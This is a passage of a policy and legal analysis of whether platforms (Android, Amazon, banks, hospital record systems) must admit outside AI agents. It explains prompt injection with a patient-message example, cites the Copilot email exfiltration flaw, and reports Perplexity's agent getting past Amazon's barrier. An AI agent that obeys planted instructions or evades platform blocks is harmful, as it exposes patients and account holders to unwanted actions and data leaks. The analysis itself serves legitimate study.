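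In January 2026 the European Commission opened a proceeding to specify what this duty means for AI on Google's Android, and in July it issued a binding decision. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open, including waking an assistant by voice, reading what is on the screen, and running AI models on the phone. Another is screen automation, which Android provides through a function called Computer Control. It opens an app in a separate virtual window and operates it in the background, for example to order groceries. Until now, only Google's services could use it.

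Google warned that giving outside apps such deep access would bypass safety guardrails and risk a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The Commission partly accepted the concern. For five of the most sensitive features, including screen automation, Google may admit only assistants that meet objective and non-discriminatory standards of privacy, security and integrity. Google and independent third parties will certify the assistants, and each assessment must finish within four weeks. Google can't add commercial conditions.

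| Deadline | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft terms for certification |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish final terms and accept applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Open the features, with one exception |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their wake words at once |

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticizes the certification scheme because Google will write the detailed criteria, approve the certifying bodies and be able to revoke certificates, all for products that compete with its own assistant, Gemini. Google may also suspend a certified assistant if it has a consistent body of evidence of serious harm to users. One criterion requires an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which an outsider can't easily measure. In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper must not choose who benefits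 from the duty.

The scheme does give Google discretion, as critics say, but software that can operate any app on a phone is riskier than the headphones and watches at issue in the Apple decision. The four-week limit prevents open-ended delays like those Particle Health alleges against Epic Systems. Much will depend on whether Gemini could meet the criteria Google sets for others. On 28 September 2026, Google asked the General Court to annul the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert.

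Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, sees the Android case as the first important test of whether the EU will use the act to keep the market for consumer AI services open. The case would not help a developer that wants to connect to a hospital's record system, because the interoperability duty in Article 6(7) applies only to operating systems and virtual assistants that the Commission has designated. The duty does not cover cloud computing, although the act lists it as a core service and many operators rent their software that way.

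The decision may still affect hospitals indirectly. From August 2027, a patient could ask a certified assistant on an Android phone to open the hospital's patient app and move an appointment. The decision binds Google but does not settle whether the hospital or the app's supplier may block the assistant.

### Refusal to deal in the United States

American law once came close to the Android Auto position, in a case about electricity. Otter Tail Power supplied 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of the towns wanted to run their own local networks, the company refused to sell them power wholesale or to carry power from other suppliers over its lines. In 1973 the Supreme Court held by four votes to three that Otter Tail had illegally used its monopoly to keep out competition. The trial court had found no engineering reason for the refusals. It had also protected the company by requiring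 it to serve the towns only at rates that covered its costs and on terms the federal power regulator approved.

The Supreme Court narrowed the duty to deal with rivals in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 law required Verizon, the dominant local telephone company in New York, to share its network with rivals. A customer of AT&T, one of those rivals, claimed that Verizon had deliberately filled rivals' orders badly. The court ruled that breaking the telephone law did not by itself break antitrust law, and that a company generally has no duty to help its competitors. It reasoned that forced sharing could discourage investment and that judges are badly placed to set prices and terms.

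The court left two possible grounds for liability. It described a 1985 decision against a ski company in Aspen, Colorado, as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. That company had ended a joint lift ticket with a smaller rival after years of cooperation and refused to sell tickets to the rival even at the normal price, which suggested it was giving up profit to harm the rival. The court also distinguished Otter Tail, which already sold other customers the service it had refused to provide, whereas Verizon had created its wholesale services only because the law required them.

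Under these precedents, an American developer has a better claim if the platform withdraws a connection it used to provide, or denies the developer a function it sells to others. Particle Health's complaint that Epic Systems cut off some of its customers is closer to *Aspen* than to *Trinko*. A developer asking for an API that doesn't exist yet will probably lose, although in Europe the platform might have to build it.

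*Trinko* also creates a difficulty in health care, because the court saw less need for antitrust law where a regulator can already compel access. An EHR supplier could argue that the information blocking rule gives federal agencies that power. The developer could reply that the agencies have seldom used it, since the court relied on regulation that was active. Verizon had paid penalties and had to report to regulators on how it served its rivals.

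A developer may avoid *Trinko* if the platform restricts its customers as well as refusing the developer access. American courts are stricter with a monopolist that stops its customers from dealing with competitors. They held Microsoft liable for restricting computer makers and internet providers from promoting Netscape. A contract that forbids a hospital from using outside agents might count as such a restriction.

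### Epic Games against Apple and Google

Epic Games sued Apple and Google in 2020 after both removed its game Fortnite from their app stores. Epic had added its own payment system to the game to avoid their commissions of up to 30%. It lost most of its case against Apple and won its case against Google.

Apple allowed iPhone users to install apps only from its own store, where its staff review each app. It defended this largely as a way to protect users from malware and fraud. Epic Games pointed out that Mac users can install software from elsewhere after Apple has scanned it automatically. Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, testified that the Mac had more malware than the company found acceptable. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld Apple's restrictions. It accepted security and privacy as legitimate reasons and found that Epic Games had not proved that a less restrictive arrangement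 would work as well without costing much more.

Epic Games won only one of its claims against Apple, under California's unfair competition law. The trial judge ordered Apple to let developers direct users to other ways of paying. Apple responded by charging 27% on those purchases and showing users a warning. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and barred it from charging anything on them. The appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but ruled that Apple could seek some compensation. The order concerns payment and doesn't require Apple to accept an app it has rejected on security grounds.

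In the Google case, a jury found in December 2023 that the company had illegally monopolised app distribution and billing on Android. Android allowed rival stores, but Google had made deals with phone makers and game developers that discouraged them from using or creating such stores. In October 2024 the judge ordered Google to carry rival app stores inside its own store for three years and to give them access to its catalogue of apps. The appeals court upheld the order in July 2025. That November, Epic and Google proposed a settlement with different terms.

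Google, too, argued that the remedy would expose users to malicious software. The judge let it screen rival stores and their apps, but only with measures comparable to those it used for its own store's apps. If a rival objected, Google would have to prove that its requirements were strictly necessary and narrowly tailored. It could charge a fee based on its actual costs. An EHR supplier could follow the same approach by giving outside agents the safety tests that its own agent has to pass.

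The burden of proof fell on different sides in the two cases. Epic Games had to show that a milder safeguard would protect iPhone users as well as Apple's did, and it failed. Google had to justify its safeguards because a jury had already found that it broke the law. A developer suing an American EHR supplier would start with the same burden Epic Games had against Apple. Its best evidence would be a safeguard that already works, such as the rule that a clinician must sign an order before it takes effect.

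### The Google search remedies

In a separate American case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, mainly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. The remedies he ordered in September 2025 took AI products into account. By then people were asking chatbots many of their questions, and Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case.

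The order bars Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app, and from requiring phone makers to take Gemini in order to get its app store. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. Those competitors must meet data security standards, accept regular audits and pose no risk to national security. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban all payments for default placement, partly because AI was already bringing new competition. He said the case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball". Google appealed in January 2026.

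The Commission reached a similar result on search data under the Digital Markets Act, addressing security through checks on the recipient. Chatbots that offer search can receive the data, but Google may first assess whether a recipient poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

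By analogy, an American court that found an EHR supplier liable for monopolisation could bar it from requiring hospitals to take its agent with the record system. Mehta's order does not require Google to let other companies' agents act in its products, so it offers little support for a claim for write access.

### From consumers to hospitals

App stores serve millions of people who each pick an app in seconds, while hospital and utility platforms sell to organisations that negotiate contracts, employ security staff and answer to regulators. Apple could argue that ordinary users can't judge whether an app is safe and value a store that judges for them. A large hospital can test an agent itself or hire someone to do so, which helps the outside developer by weakening the platform's case for deciding on the hospital's behalf. But a small clinic may be no better at judging safety than a phone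 user, and patients bear much of the harm without having signed anything.

The difference also affects how a developer proves market power. In the Apple case, Epic Games tried to define a market of only iPhone apps. The appeals court required evidence that buyers didn't know about Apple's restrictions when they chose the phone. The rule comes from a 1992 Supreme Court case in which Kodak had restricted independent repair firms' supply of photocopier parts. A hospital with lawyers will usually know what its contract allows, so this argument would be hard to make about terms that were there from the start. It would be stronger if the platform tightened its terms after the hospital had installed the system, as SAP and Slack did with their API rules.

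Without such a narrow market, Epic Systems' share of American hospitals may be too small to count as a monopoly. European law is more favourable to developers, because courts can find dominance at market shares below 50% and presume it above that level. The market may also be defined as a single country, and one supplier can serve most of the hospitals in a small country.

The table below gives the likely results for five kinds of refusal. It assumes that the developer has proved that the platform is dominant and that the platform has no valid safety reason.

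| What the platform does to an outside agent | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts off a connection it used to allow | Probably illegal, as in the WhatsApp order | Possibly illegal, if the platform gave up profit to harm a rival |
| Refuses a function it sells to others | Probably illegal, under the Android Auto judgment | Possibly illegal, as in *Otter Tail* |
| Won't build a function that only its own agent has | May have to build it, for a fee | Probably legal, under *Trinko* |
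| Connects the agent on worse terms than its own | Depends on the circumstances, as in *Google Shopping* | Usually legal |
| Keeps a system closed that it never opened to anyone | Legal unless access is indispensable | Probably legal |

The last row describes many industrial control systems, whose suppliers never published the protocols used to change a controller's program. An AI developer would need to show that no substitute exists, and a plant that can buy another supplier's controllers arguably has one. However, many suppliers now support open standards such as OPC UA, and a European court might consider that part of the system open. A dominant supplier that provided the interface to other companies but denied it to a rival's AI would then be at greater legal risk.

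### Do these rules deter investment or fit AI badly?

Critics of access duties say that a company will invest less if it has to share the result. The Supreme Court gave this reason in *Trinko*. The Court of Justice used it in the Android Auto case to justify the strict *Bronner* test for facilities that a company builds for its own use. It reasoned that the concern does not apply to platforms built for outsiders, because the company already planned to share them.

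The answer is sound for existing platforms but less so for ones not yet designed. The law is strictest with companies that open their systems, so a supplier might avoid the duty to give access by keeping its next product closed. Epic Systems is now planning its incoming MCP connections, and it might expose fewer functions if it expected courts to treat each one as permanently open. The Android Auto judgment reduces this risk by letting platforms charge a fee and refuse access on security grounds. The Digital Markets Act requires free access, so gatekeepers have to recover their costs elsewhere.

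Apple's conduct offers some evidence for the critics. In 2024 it delayed several features in the EU, including one for controlling an iPhone from a Mac, and blamed the act's interoperability requirements. But Apple was also contesting those requirements, and holding back a popular feature puts pressure on regulators, so the delay doesn't show how much the requirements discouraged Apple from investing.

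The cases also move slowly compared with AI. Enel asked for access in 2018, and the Italian courts finished with the matter in 2025. Google doesn't have to open most of the Android features until August 2027, when assistants may work quite differently. The Commission tried to allow for this by requiring Google to share any new function of the 11 features as soon as its own services get it. Wolters Kluwer points out that such flexible wording makes compliance harder to check. The Commission's draft often named particular APIs that Google had to open, which outsiders could have tested, but for several features the final version describes only the result Google must achieve.

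Existing law also gives little guidance on how reliable an agent must be. A conventional app either uses a template correctly or doesn't, and the platform can test it once. An AI agent may handle a hundred bookings well and get the next one wrong, and its developer may replace the underlying model at any time. Courts have mostly treated security as a question of whether a platform may refuse a connection. They have not decided what error rate would justify refusing an agent, or whether a platform may require a new test each time the model changes.

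## Is a customer's permission enough for an AI agent to act?

An outside developer that can't get API access can ask the platform's customer for permission instead. An agent can then use the customer's login to do whatever the customer could do by hand. The platform may forbid this even though the customer has authorised it. SAP's policy, for example, arguably forbids the screen automation that Salesforce demonstrated.

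American courts have mostly handled this conflict under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking. It makes a person liable for intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization". Congress did not define the phrase, so judges have had to decide whose authorisation counts when a company owns the computer and a customer holds the account.

### Facebook v. Power Ventures

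The leading case came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and much of the American West. Power Ventures ran a website where people could manage several social networks together. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 people who each brought in 100 new friends, and it sent invitations through users' Facebook accounts with their permission. Facebook ordered it in writing to stop and blocked its internet address. Power Ventures switched addresses and continued.

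In 2016 the court held that Power Ventures could arguably rely on its users' permission until Facebook's letter arrived, but needed Facebook's permission after that. The judges compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and walks into the bank with a shotgun. The bank may throw him out, and his friend's consent doesn't entitle him to return. The judges also said that violating a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the hacking law. A platform could therefore override its users' permission, but it had to tell the developer directly.

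The same court later limited the veto to systems that require a login. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), it held that the CFAA probably doesn't cover collecting data from web pages open to everyone. But the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser called Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can find products on Amazon and buy them through the user's own account. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes Amazon's version of the dispute. Amazon told Perplexity that agents had to identify themselves as agents and that Comet was not allowed in its store. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's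 chief executive twice in September and sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law.

Perplexity replied that only its users had accessed Amazon's servers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It also said that users' login details stayed on their own computers, and that Amazon cared more about showing people ads than about making shopping easier (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool*, 2025). Amazon has a commercial interest in the outcome because it earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and an agent that shops for someone does not need to view the ads. Amazon is also developing its own shopping tools.

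In March 2026 the district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts. It found that Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect and cancelled it on 4 August.

The appeals court's reasoning depends on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, credits the clearest description to a brief supporting Perplexity, filed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, with Mozilla and others. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks the Assistant to find something, it takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon.

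The court read the CFAA as covering a person who enters a computer system and called the Assistant "a tool, not a person", so it treated the user, not Perplexity, as having accessed Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Power Ventures was different because its own systems had sent messages directly on Facebook. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for using agents. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including evidence that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price.

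The ruling is narrow. It concerns a temporary order, so the trial court could still decide differently on fuller evidence. The judges limited it to the two hacking laws and suggested that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. They wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision, but a comment published with the article points out that if users are the ones who access Amazon, Amazon could pursue them.

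Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later, this time relying on contract law. Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's servers did. Perplexity won because the court accepted that those servers had not contacted Amazon's directly, so it would lose the basis for its victory if Amazon could prove that they had.

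Amazon can also block agents by technical means. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, a personal AI agent from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. No court has ordered Amazon to let such agents in. Perplexity's victory under the hacking laws lets it try to serve its users on Amazon, but does not prevent Amazon from trying to stop it.

Two of Amazon's objections to Muse are about security. Amazon says the agent doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent can use those details without seeing them. Both problems can be addressed without a ban, since an agent can identify itself and use a token that the customer can cancel. Amazon goes further and wants any business to be able to refuse any agent. Its own tool, Buy For Me, buys from other companies' websites, and in January 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon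 had listed their products without asking. Amazon let them opt out, and by that standard Meta should have removed Amazon when Amazon asked.

### Who should hold the right to admit an agent?

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) treat the dispute as one about property. Amazon owns its servers and the customer holds an account, but neither fact settles who gets to decide whether the customer must click the buttons in person. Zhang and Xu call the customer's possible claim a delegation right, meaning the authority to let an automated proxy use privileges the account already carries. The customer must be able to withdraw this authority, and the proxy can do nothing the customer couldn't.

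They compare three arrangements. Under Platform Control, the platform may exclude any agent. Under User Control, the customer may appoint any agent. Under Certified Delegation, the platform must accept an agent that meets verifiable standards, such as clear authorisation, an audit trail and respect for rate limits, but may refuse one that doesn't.

Whether a platform can veto an agent its customer has approved matters because the customer and the developer spend money on the connection before they know the platform's terms. A platform with a veto can wait until the developer has adapted its agent and then demand a large share of the benefit. Economists call this hold-up, and developers who expect it invest less.

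Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent creates a benefit of 30 when the customer, the developer and the platform all cooperate, and costs the developer 11 to build. Zhang and Xu divide the benefit by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join. If the platform has a veto, the agent creates no benefit unless all three cooperate, so each gets 10 and the developer would lose 1 by building the agent. Now suppose the customer has the right to appoint the agent, and the agent would create a benefit of 24 even without the platform's help. The customer and the developer then get 14 each and the platform gets 2, so the developer earns 3 after costs and builds the agent.

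User Control creates a different problem. Suppose a careless agent would cause harm of 8 to other people, and checks costing 2 would prevent it. Because the developer bears none of the harm, it skips the checks unless certification requires them.

| | Platform Control | User Control | Certified Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of the benefit | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Cost of building the agent | 11 | 11 | 11 |
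| Cost of safety checks | – | 0 | 2 |
| Developer's profit | −1, so it doesn't build | 3 | 1 |
| Harm to other people | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total benefit after all costs and harm | 0 | 11 | 17 |

The result depends on how much the checks cost. If they cost 4, the developer would lose 1 and give up, although the agent would still produce a total benefit of 15. Whoever writes the standard can therefore exclude agents by making it expensive to meet. The same objection applies to letting Google write the criteria for assistants on Android. The platform's share also falls from 10 to 2, which may weaken its incentive to invest in security.

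In Zhang and Xu's model, Platform Control does better when identity protection, privacy or harm to outsiders matters most, and User Control does better when most of the value comes from the customer's and developer's work. They describe their simulations as illustrations. The right they propose would not let an agent override access controls, so Perplexity might lose its protection if it did what Amazon alleges it did in August 2025. The right also would not require platforms to write new APIs. A hospital's agent could cancel an appointment through the screen, as a receptionist does, but Epic Systems would not have to add a function for it.

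### Can agents use any interface anyway?

The legal question would matter less if platforms couldn't keep agents out. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that things are heading roughly that way. Large language models can translate between data formats and write the code that joins two APIs, work that used to take engineers weeks. Where there is no API, they can use the on-screen interface. The paper concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent can replicate anything a person can do on a computer, so interoperability becomes cheap and practically unavoidable.

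Their main evidence is WebArena, which tests how well agents carry out tasks on realistic websites. The best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people, and agents have continued to improve since then. But WebArena uses copies of websites with no measures to block agents, so it doesn't measure how well agents work on platforms that try to block them.

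Platforms resist, with mixed results. Perplexity reportedly needed less than a day to get past Amazon's barrier, which supports Marro and Torr. But Amazon could then sue, and could later block Muse. A platform can also ask for something an agent doesn't have, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. An agent could get past many barriers by posing as a person, but the operator would lose the record of what the agent did. Evading detection is also riskier for a hospital than for a shopper. If a supplier detects the agent and locks the account, the hospital may be unable to book patients until someone restores access.

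Official connections also cost less to use. An agent working through screens has to look at each page and decide what to do, so moving one appointment can take many calls to an AI model, while an API needs two or three requests. Marro and Torr accept that APIs are more efficient but think screen automation is efficient enough. That is plausible for occasional tasks or for old software with no API. The difference would be significant for a hospital that handles thousands of appointments a week, although falling prices for AI models will reduce it.

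The best agent's January score meant that it failed about 28 tasks in 100, compared with 22 for the human testers. The testers were students, not staff who used the software every day, so a trained receptionist would probably do better than both. A failure that the agent reports causes delay, but changing the wrong record causes harm. Marro and Torr also warn that a malicious web page can trick an agent into revealing passwords or taking actions its user never wanted. Their argument shows that a platform can't keep agents out for good by withholding an API, but it doesn't make uninvited access suitable for critical work.

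### Banks and their customers' passwords

Banks have faced this conflict since the late 1990s, when companies such as Yodlee began asking people for their online banking passwords. The companies logged in as the customer and copied the data into budgeting tools, a practice known as screen scraping. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, estimates that by the 2020s at least 100 million Americans had let an outside company use their account data.

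The customers had given permission by sharing their passwords, but a password opens the whole account, and the bank can't easily tell whether the company, the customer or a thief is using it. Customers also may not understand what they have agreed to. In 2021 Plaid, a large American company that connects apps to bank accounts, agreed to pay $58 million to settle claims that its login screens resembled the banks' own and that it collected more data than it needed. Plaid denied wrongdoing.

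Banks' security measures could also help their own products. In 2019 the American bank PNC tightened its security, and many customers could no longer link their accounts to the payment app Venmo. PNC suggested they use Zelle, a payment service it owned with other large banks. Both the security concern and the commercial benefit were real, which is why regulators elsewhere did not leave the decision to banks.

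### Bank APIs in Europe

Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, banks lost their veto over which companies could read customers' accounts or start payments, but a customer's permission is not enough on its own. The company must register with a national regulator or obtain a licence. Since September 2019 it has also had to identify itself to the bank with a digital certificate, which ended scraping by companies posing as customers. Most banks provide an API for these companies. They cannot demand a contract or a fee, may refuse a company only for objective reasons connected with unauthorised access or fraud, and must report any refusal to the regulator. If someone makes an unauthorised payment through such a company, the bank normally refunds the customer and can recover the money from the company if it was at fault.

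This closely resembles Certified Delegation, and the results have been mixed. A 2023 study for the European Commission estimated that building the APIs cost banks a one-off total of about €2.2 billion. Fintech companies complained that many APIs were unreliable or added needless steps. A bank that earns nothing from a connection has little reason to make it work well, and a capped access fee creates a similar problem. In November 2025 the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed a new regulation that would ban specific obstacles.

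Fraud fell after the directive, probably because of its separate requirement that customers confirm most electronic payments in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. The Commission's study estimated that this check prevents about €0.9 billion of fraud a year. In 2024 European regulators reported that the card fraud rate was about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the check may not apply. Payments abroad are riskier in any case, and none of these figures isolates the effect of replacing passwords with APIs.

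Britain pushed its banks harder. In 2016 its competition authority found that only 3% of personal customers changed bank in a year, and ordered the nine largest banks to build a common set of APIs. More than 15 million people and businesses were using them by July 2025, but few customers changed banks as a result. The industry's switching service moved about 1 million accounts in 2016 and 1.2 million in 2024. Competition has gained more from services built on top of the account. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, by Babina and colleagues, found that investment in fintech companies rose after governments adopted such policies, and that sharing data helped small British firms borrow from new lenders.

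Customers can also be tricked into giving permission. In Britain, criminals stole about £450 million in 2024 by deceiving people into authorising payments, mostly ordinary bank transfers. Since October 2024 banks have had to refund most victims, up to £85,000 each. Some British customers can give a company continuing permission to move money between their own accounts, with a cap on each payment and on the total. An AI agent could use the same kind of limited permission, so that a mistake or a fraud could cost no more than the total cap.

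### The American rule and JPMorgan's charges

In the United States, a 2010 law gives consumers a right to their financial data, but the CFPB did not issue a full rule until October 2024. The rule required banks to share data, free and through an API, with companies their customers had authorised. These companies could read accounts and get the details needed to set up a payment, but the rule gave them no general right to act in the account. Banks sued the day it came out. Part of the dispute is over the word "consumer", which the 2010 law defines to include an individual's "agent, trustee, or representative". The banks argued that a data company isn't a representative in this sense. If they are right, a customer's permission doesn't give the company a right to the data.

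Under new leadership, the CFPB began reconsidering the rule in 2025, asking among other things whether banks should be able to charge. In October 2025 a federal judge barred the agency from enforcing the rule until it had finished its review.

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had already sent data companies a list of prices. *Forbes* estimated in July 2025 that the charges could cost Plaid $300 million a year, more than three quarters of its revenue. JPMorgan said that its systems had received 1.89 billion data requests from such companies in June, and that customers had prompted only 13% of them. This is better evidence of load than SAP offered for its restrictions. But JPMorgan could address that load by limiting background requests, without charging for the ones customers prompt. It also competes with many of the apps that use the data.

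By November 2025 the bank had agreed terms with companies responsible for more than 95% of the requests, including Plaid and Yodlee, at lower prices than it first proposed. The prices are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they reflect the bank's costs. A new developer may lack the bargaining power of a large company like Plaid and have to accept the prices it is offered.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
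|---|---|---|---|
| May a bank refuse a company the customer has chosen? | Only for objective reasons connected with unauthorised access or fraud | Much the same as in the EU | Largely yes, while the CFPB cannot enforce its rule |
| Who vets the company? | National regulators | The Financial Conduct Authority | Mainly the banks, through contracts |
| Price of basic access | Free | Free | Set by negotiation |
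| Does the access include payments? | Yes, normally with the customer confirming each one | Yes, including repeated payments within a cap | The 2024 rule covers data and payment details only |

### When the customer is a hospital

A hospital's permission differs from a shopper's partly in who gives it. A nurse has a login to the electronic health record (EHR), but the hospital holds the account. The nurse can't give the login to an agent, and US security rules for health data require a unique identity for each user.

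Perplexity's victory would probably not protect a hospital's scheduling agent. Such an agent normally runs on its developer's servers and answers calls when no employee is watching, which is close to the situation the Ninth Circuit left open. If the hospital runs the EHR on its own machines, it can authorise access to them, and the supplier would have to rely on its contract. If the supplier hosts the software, its position is closer to Facebook's against Power Ventures.

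Contracts usually favour the platform. Epic Systems' terms, for example, require Epic's consent as well as the hospital's. But American health law gives a hospital's request more force than a shopper's. A supplier that refuses a hospital's request needs an exception to the information blocking rule, whereas Amazon can refuse a shopper's agent without giving a reason. PointClickCare came up against this rule when it blocked software that nursing homes had allowed into their records.

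A shopper who picks a bad agent mostly loses their own money, but a hospital that picks one can expose the data of patients who did not choose the agent, may not know it exists and usually can't withdraw the permission. Bank records raise a milder version of this problem because they name the people on the other side of each payment, and European data protection authorities restrict what an outside company may do with those names. In a hospital, nearly all the data concern someone other than the account holder. Zhang and Xu would protect an agent only if it exposed no third person's data beyond what its task required, and an agent with a receptionist's full view of the records would struggle to meet that condition.

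The hospital's permission is therefore good evidence that the agent is useful to the hospital, and weaker evidence that patients are safe with it. The hospital does owe patients legal duties, while a shopper has no such duties to anyone. The same is true of a water company that lets an agent adjust its pumps. Households can't opt out of the result, but they can complain to a regulator that has power over the company. The regulator often has no power over the supplier of the control system.

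## Does keeping outside AI systems out make critical systems safer?

A hospital's consent does not protect its patients from a badly made agent, so platforms argue that somebody else has to check the agent before it connects. Many clinics and small water companies employ nobody who could test an AI agent, and platforms are often well placed to do it. A supplier whose software runs in hundreds of hospitals can notice misuse that each hospital would see only a small part of, and it can disconnect a dangerous product everywhere at once.

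Keeping an agent out removes one route for attackers and one source of mistakes. But the operator may replace the agent with something riskier, such as screen automation that uses an employee's login. Limiting the agent's access instead of blocking it might have given the same protection.

### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

The most serious new danger is prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in the material an AI agent processes. A large language model receives its own instructions and that material as a single stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell who wrote which part. If a patient sends a message through a hospital's portal that includes a line telling the scheduling agent to cancel every appointment on Thursday, the agent may do so. Programmers can usually keep data and commands apart in conventional software, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned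 in December 2025 that developers may never fully manage this with language models.

An agent with read-only access might give a false summary, or leak private data if it can also send messages. With write access, it could cancel appointments.

Tests published in 2026 by AI companies and outside researchers show broadly the same pattern. Current agents ignore most planted instructions, and added safeguards lower the success rate further, but attackers who can try many times are much more likely to succeed than those who try once. To use invented figures, if one planted message in 200 works and an attacker sends 1,000, the chance that all of them fail is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or less than 1%, assuming the attempts are independent. An agent connected to hundreds of hospitals gives an attacker many places to plant messages.

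The harm a successful attack can do depends mainly on the agent's permissions. If the hospital's agent can change only the appointments of the patient who wrote the message, an attacker can cancel only their own. SAP's guidance on MCP recommends tokens that limit permissions in this way. Such limits work less well when an agent must read one person's text and act on another's record, as when it reads suppliers' invoices and updates the bank details the firm uses to pay them. In that case, a person can approve the change before it takes effect.

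The platform's own agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed that a single email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot send a company's confidential data to an attacker, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that it had affected no customers. Prompt injection is therefore a good reason to limit what any agent may do, but a weak reason to admit only the platform's own.

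An outside product adds a risk that the platform's own does not, because a second company holds the access credentials. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chat product that many firms had connected to Salesforce, and used them to copy customer data. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesforce listed Drift in its marketplace, but that did not prevent the attack. Salesforce's ability to cut off Drift everywhere at once was more useful, and a platform can keep that ability without turning products away in advance.

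### The suit over patient records

The best evidence for screening in health care comes from a case about people who misstated why they wanted records. In January 2026, Epic Systems, the health systems Reid Health, Trinity Health and UMass Memorial, and the health technology provider OCHIN sued Health Gorilla and several of its clients. Health Gorilla is an implementer, which means it connects organisations to Carequality and TEFCA, the networks American hospitals use to exchange records, and has to vet the organisations it connects. Epic is also an implementer, and the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026) describes Health Gorilla as Epic's competitor.

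The plaintiffs say that Health Gorilla's clients took nearly 300,000 patient records by claiming to need them for treatment, and profited from them, partly by marketing them to lawyers looking for clients. According to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, the complaint describes shell companies, fictitious websites and fake provider numbers. It also alleges that the companies added clinically useless documents to the networks to appear to be treating patients.

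| Company | What the plaintiffs allege | What the company says |
|---|---|---|
| GuardDog Telehealth | Took records for law firms while claiming a treatment purpose | Admitted this in court, then said its services were for treatment |
| SelfRx | Took more than 100,000 records | Asked for the records of 21 patients and received those of 15 |
| RavillaMed | Took more than 17,000 records in August 2025 and 10,000 more in October, and returned far fewer | Asked the court to dismiss the case |
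| Health Gorilla | Connected such companies without proper checks | Says it suspended the connections and investigated once it learned of the allegations |

GuardDog's admission is the strongest evidence that the misuse was real. Epic Systems' *Defendant GuardDog Telehealth Admits to Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026) quotes a March 2026 court filing in which the company stated that its planned care for patients "did not happen". It had spent its whole existence obtaining and summarising records for law firms. The agreed order permanently bars GuardDog from requesting records through either network and gives it a week to delete the records it holds. The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla* lists the injunction as granted.

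The admission is weaker evidence against Health Gorilla. GuardDog told the court it had believed that Health Gorilla knew about its business. Days later, in a joint statement with Health Gorilla, a co-owner of GuardDog said that GuardDog had always told Health Gorilla its services were for treatment, "and they were". GuardDog had reasons to make both statements, since the first released it from the lawsuit without paying damages and the second supported a business partner. Keeler, in *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, points out that the admissions do not bind the other defendants, although the plaintiffs may use them as evidence.

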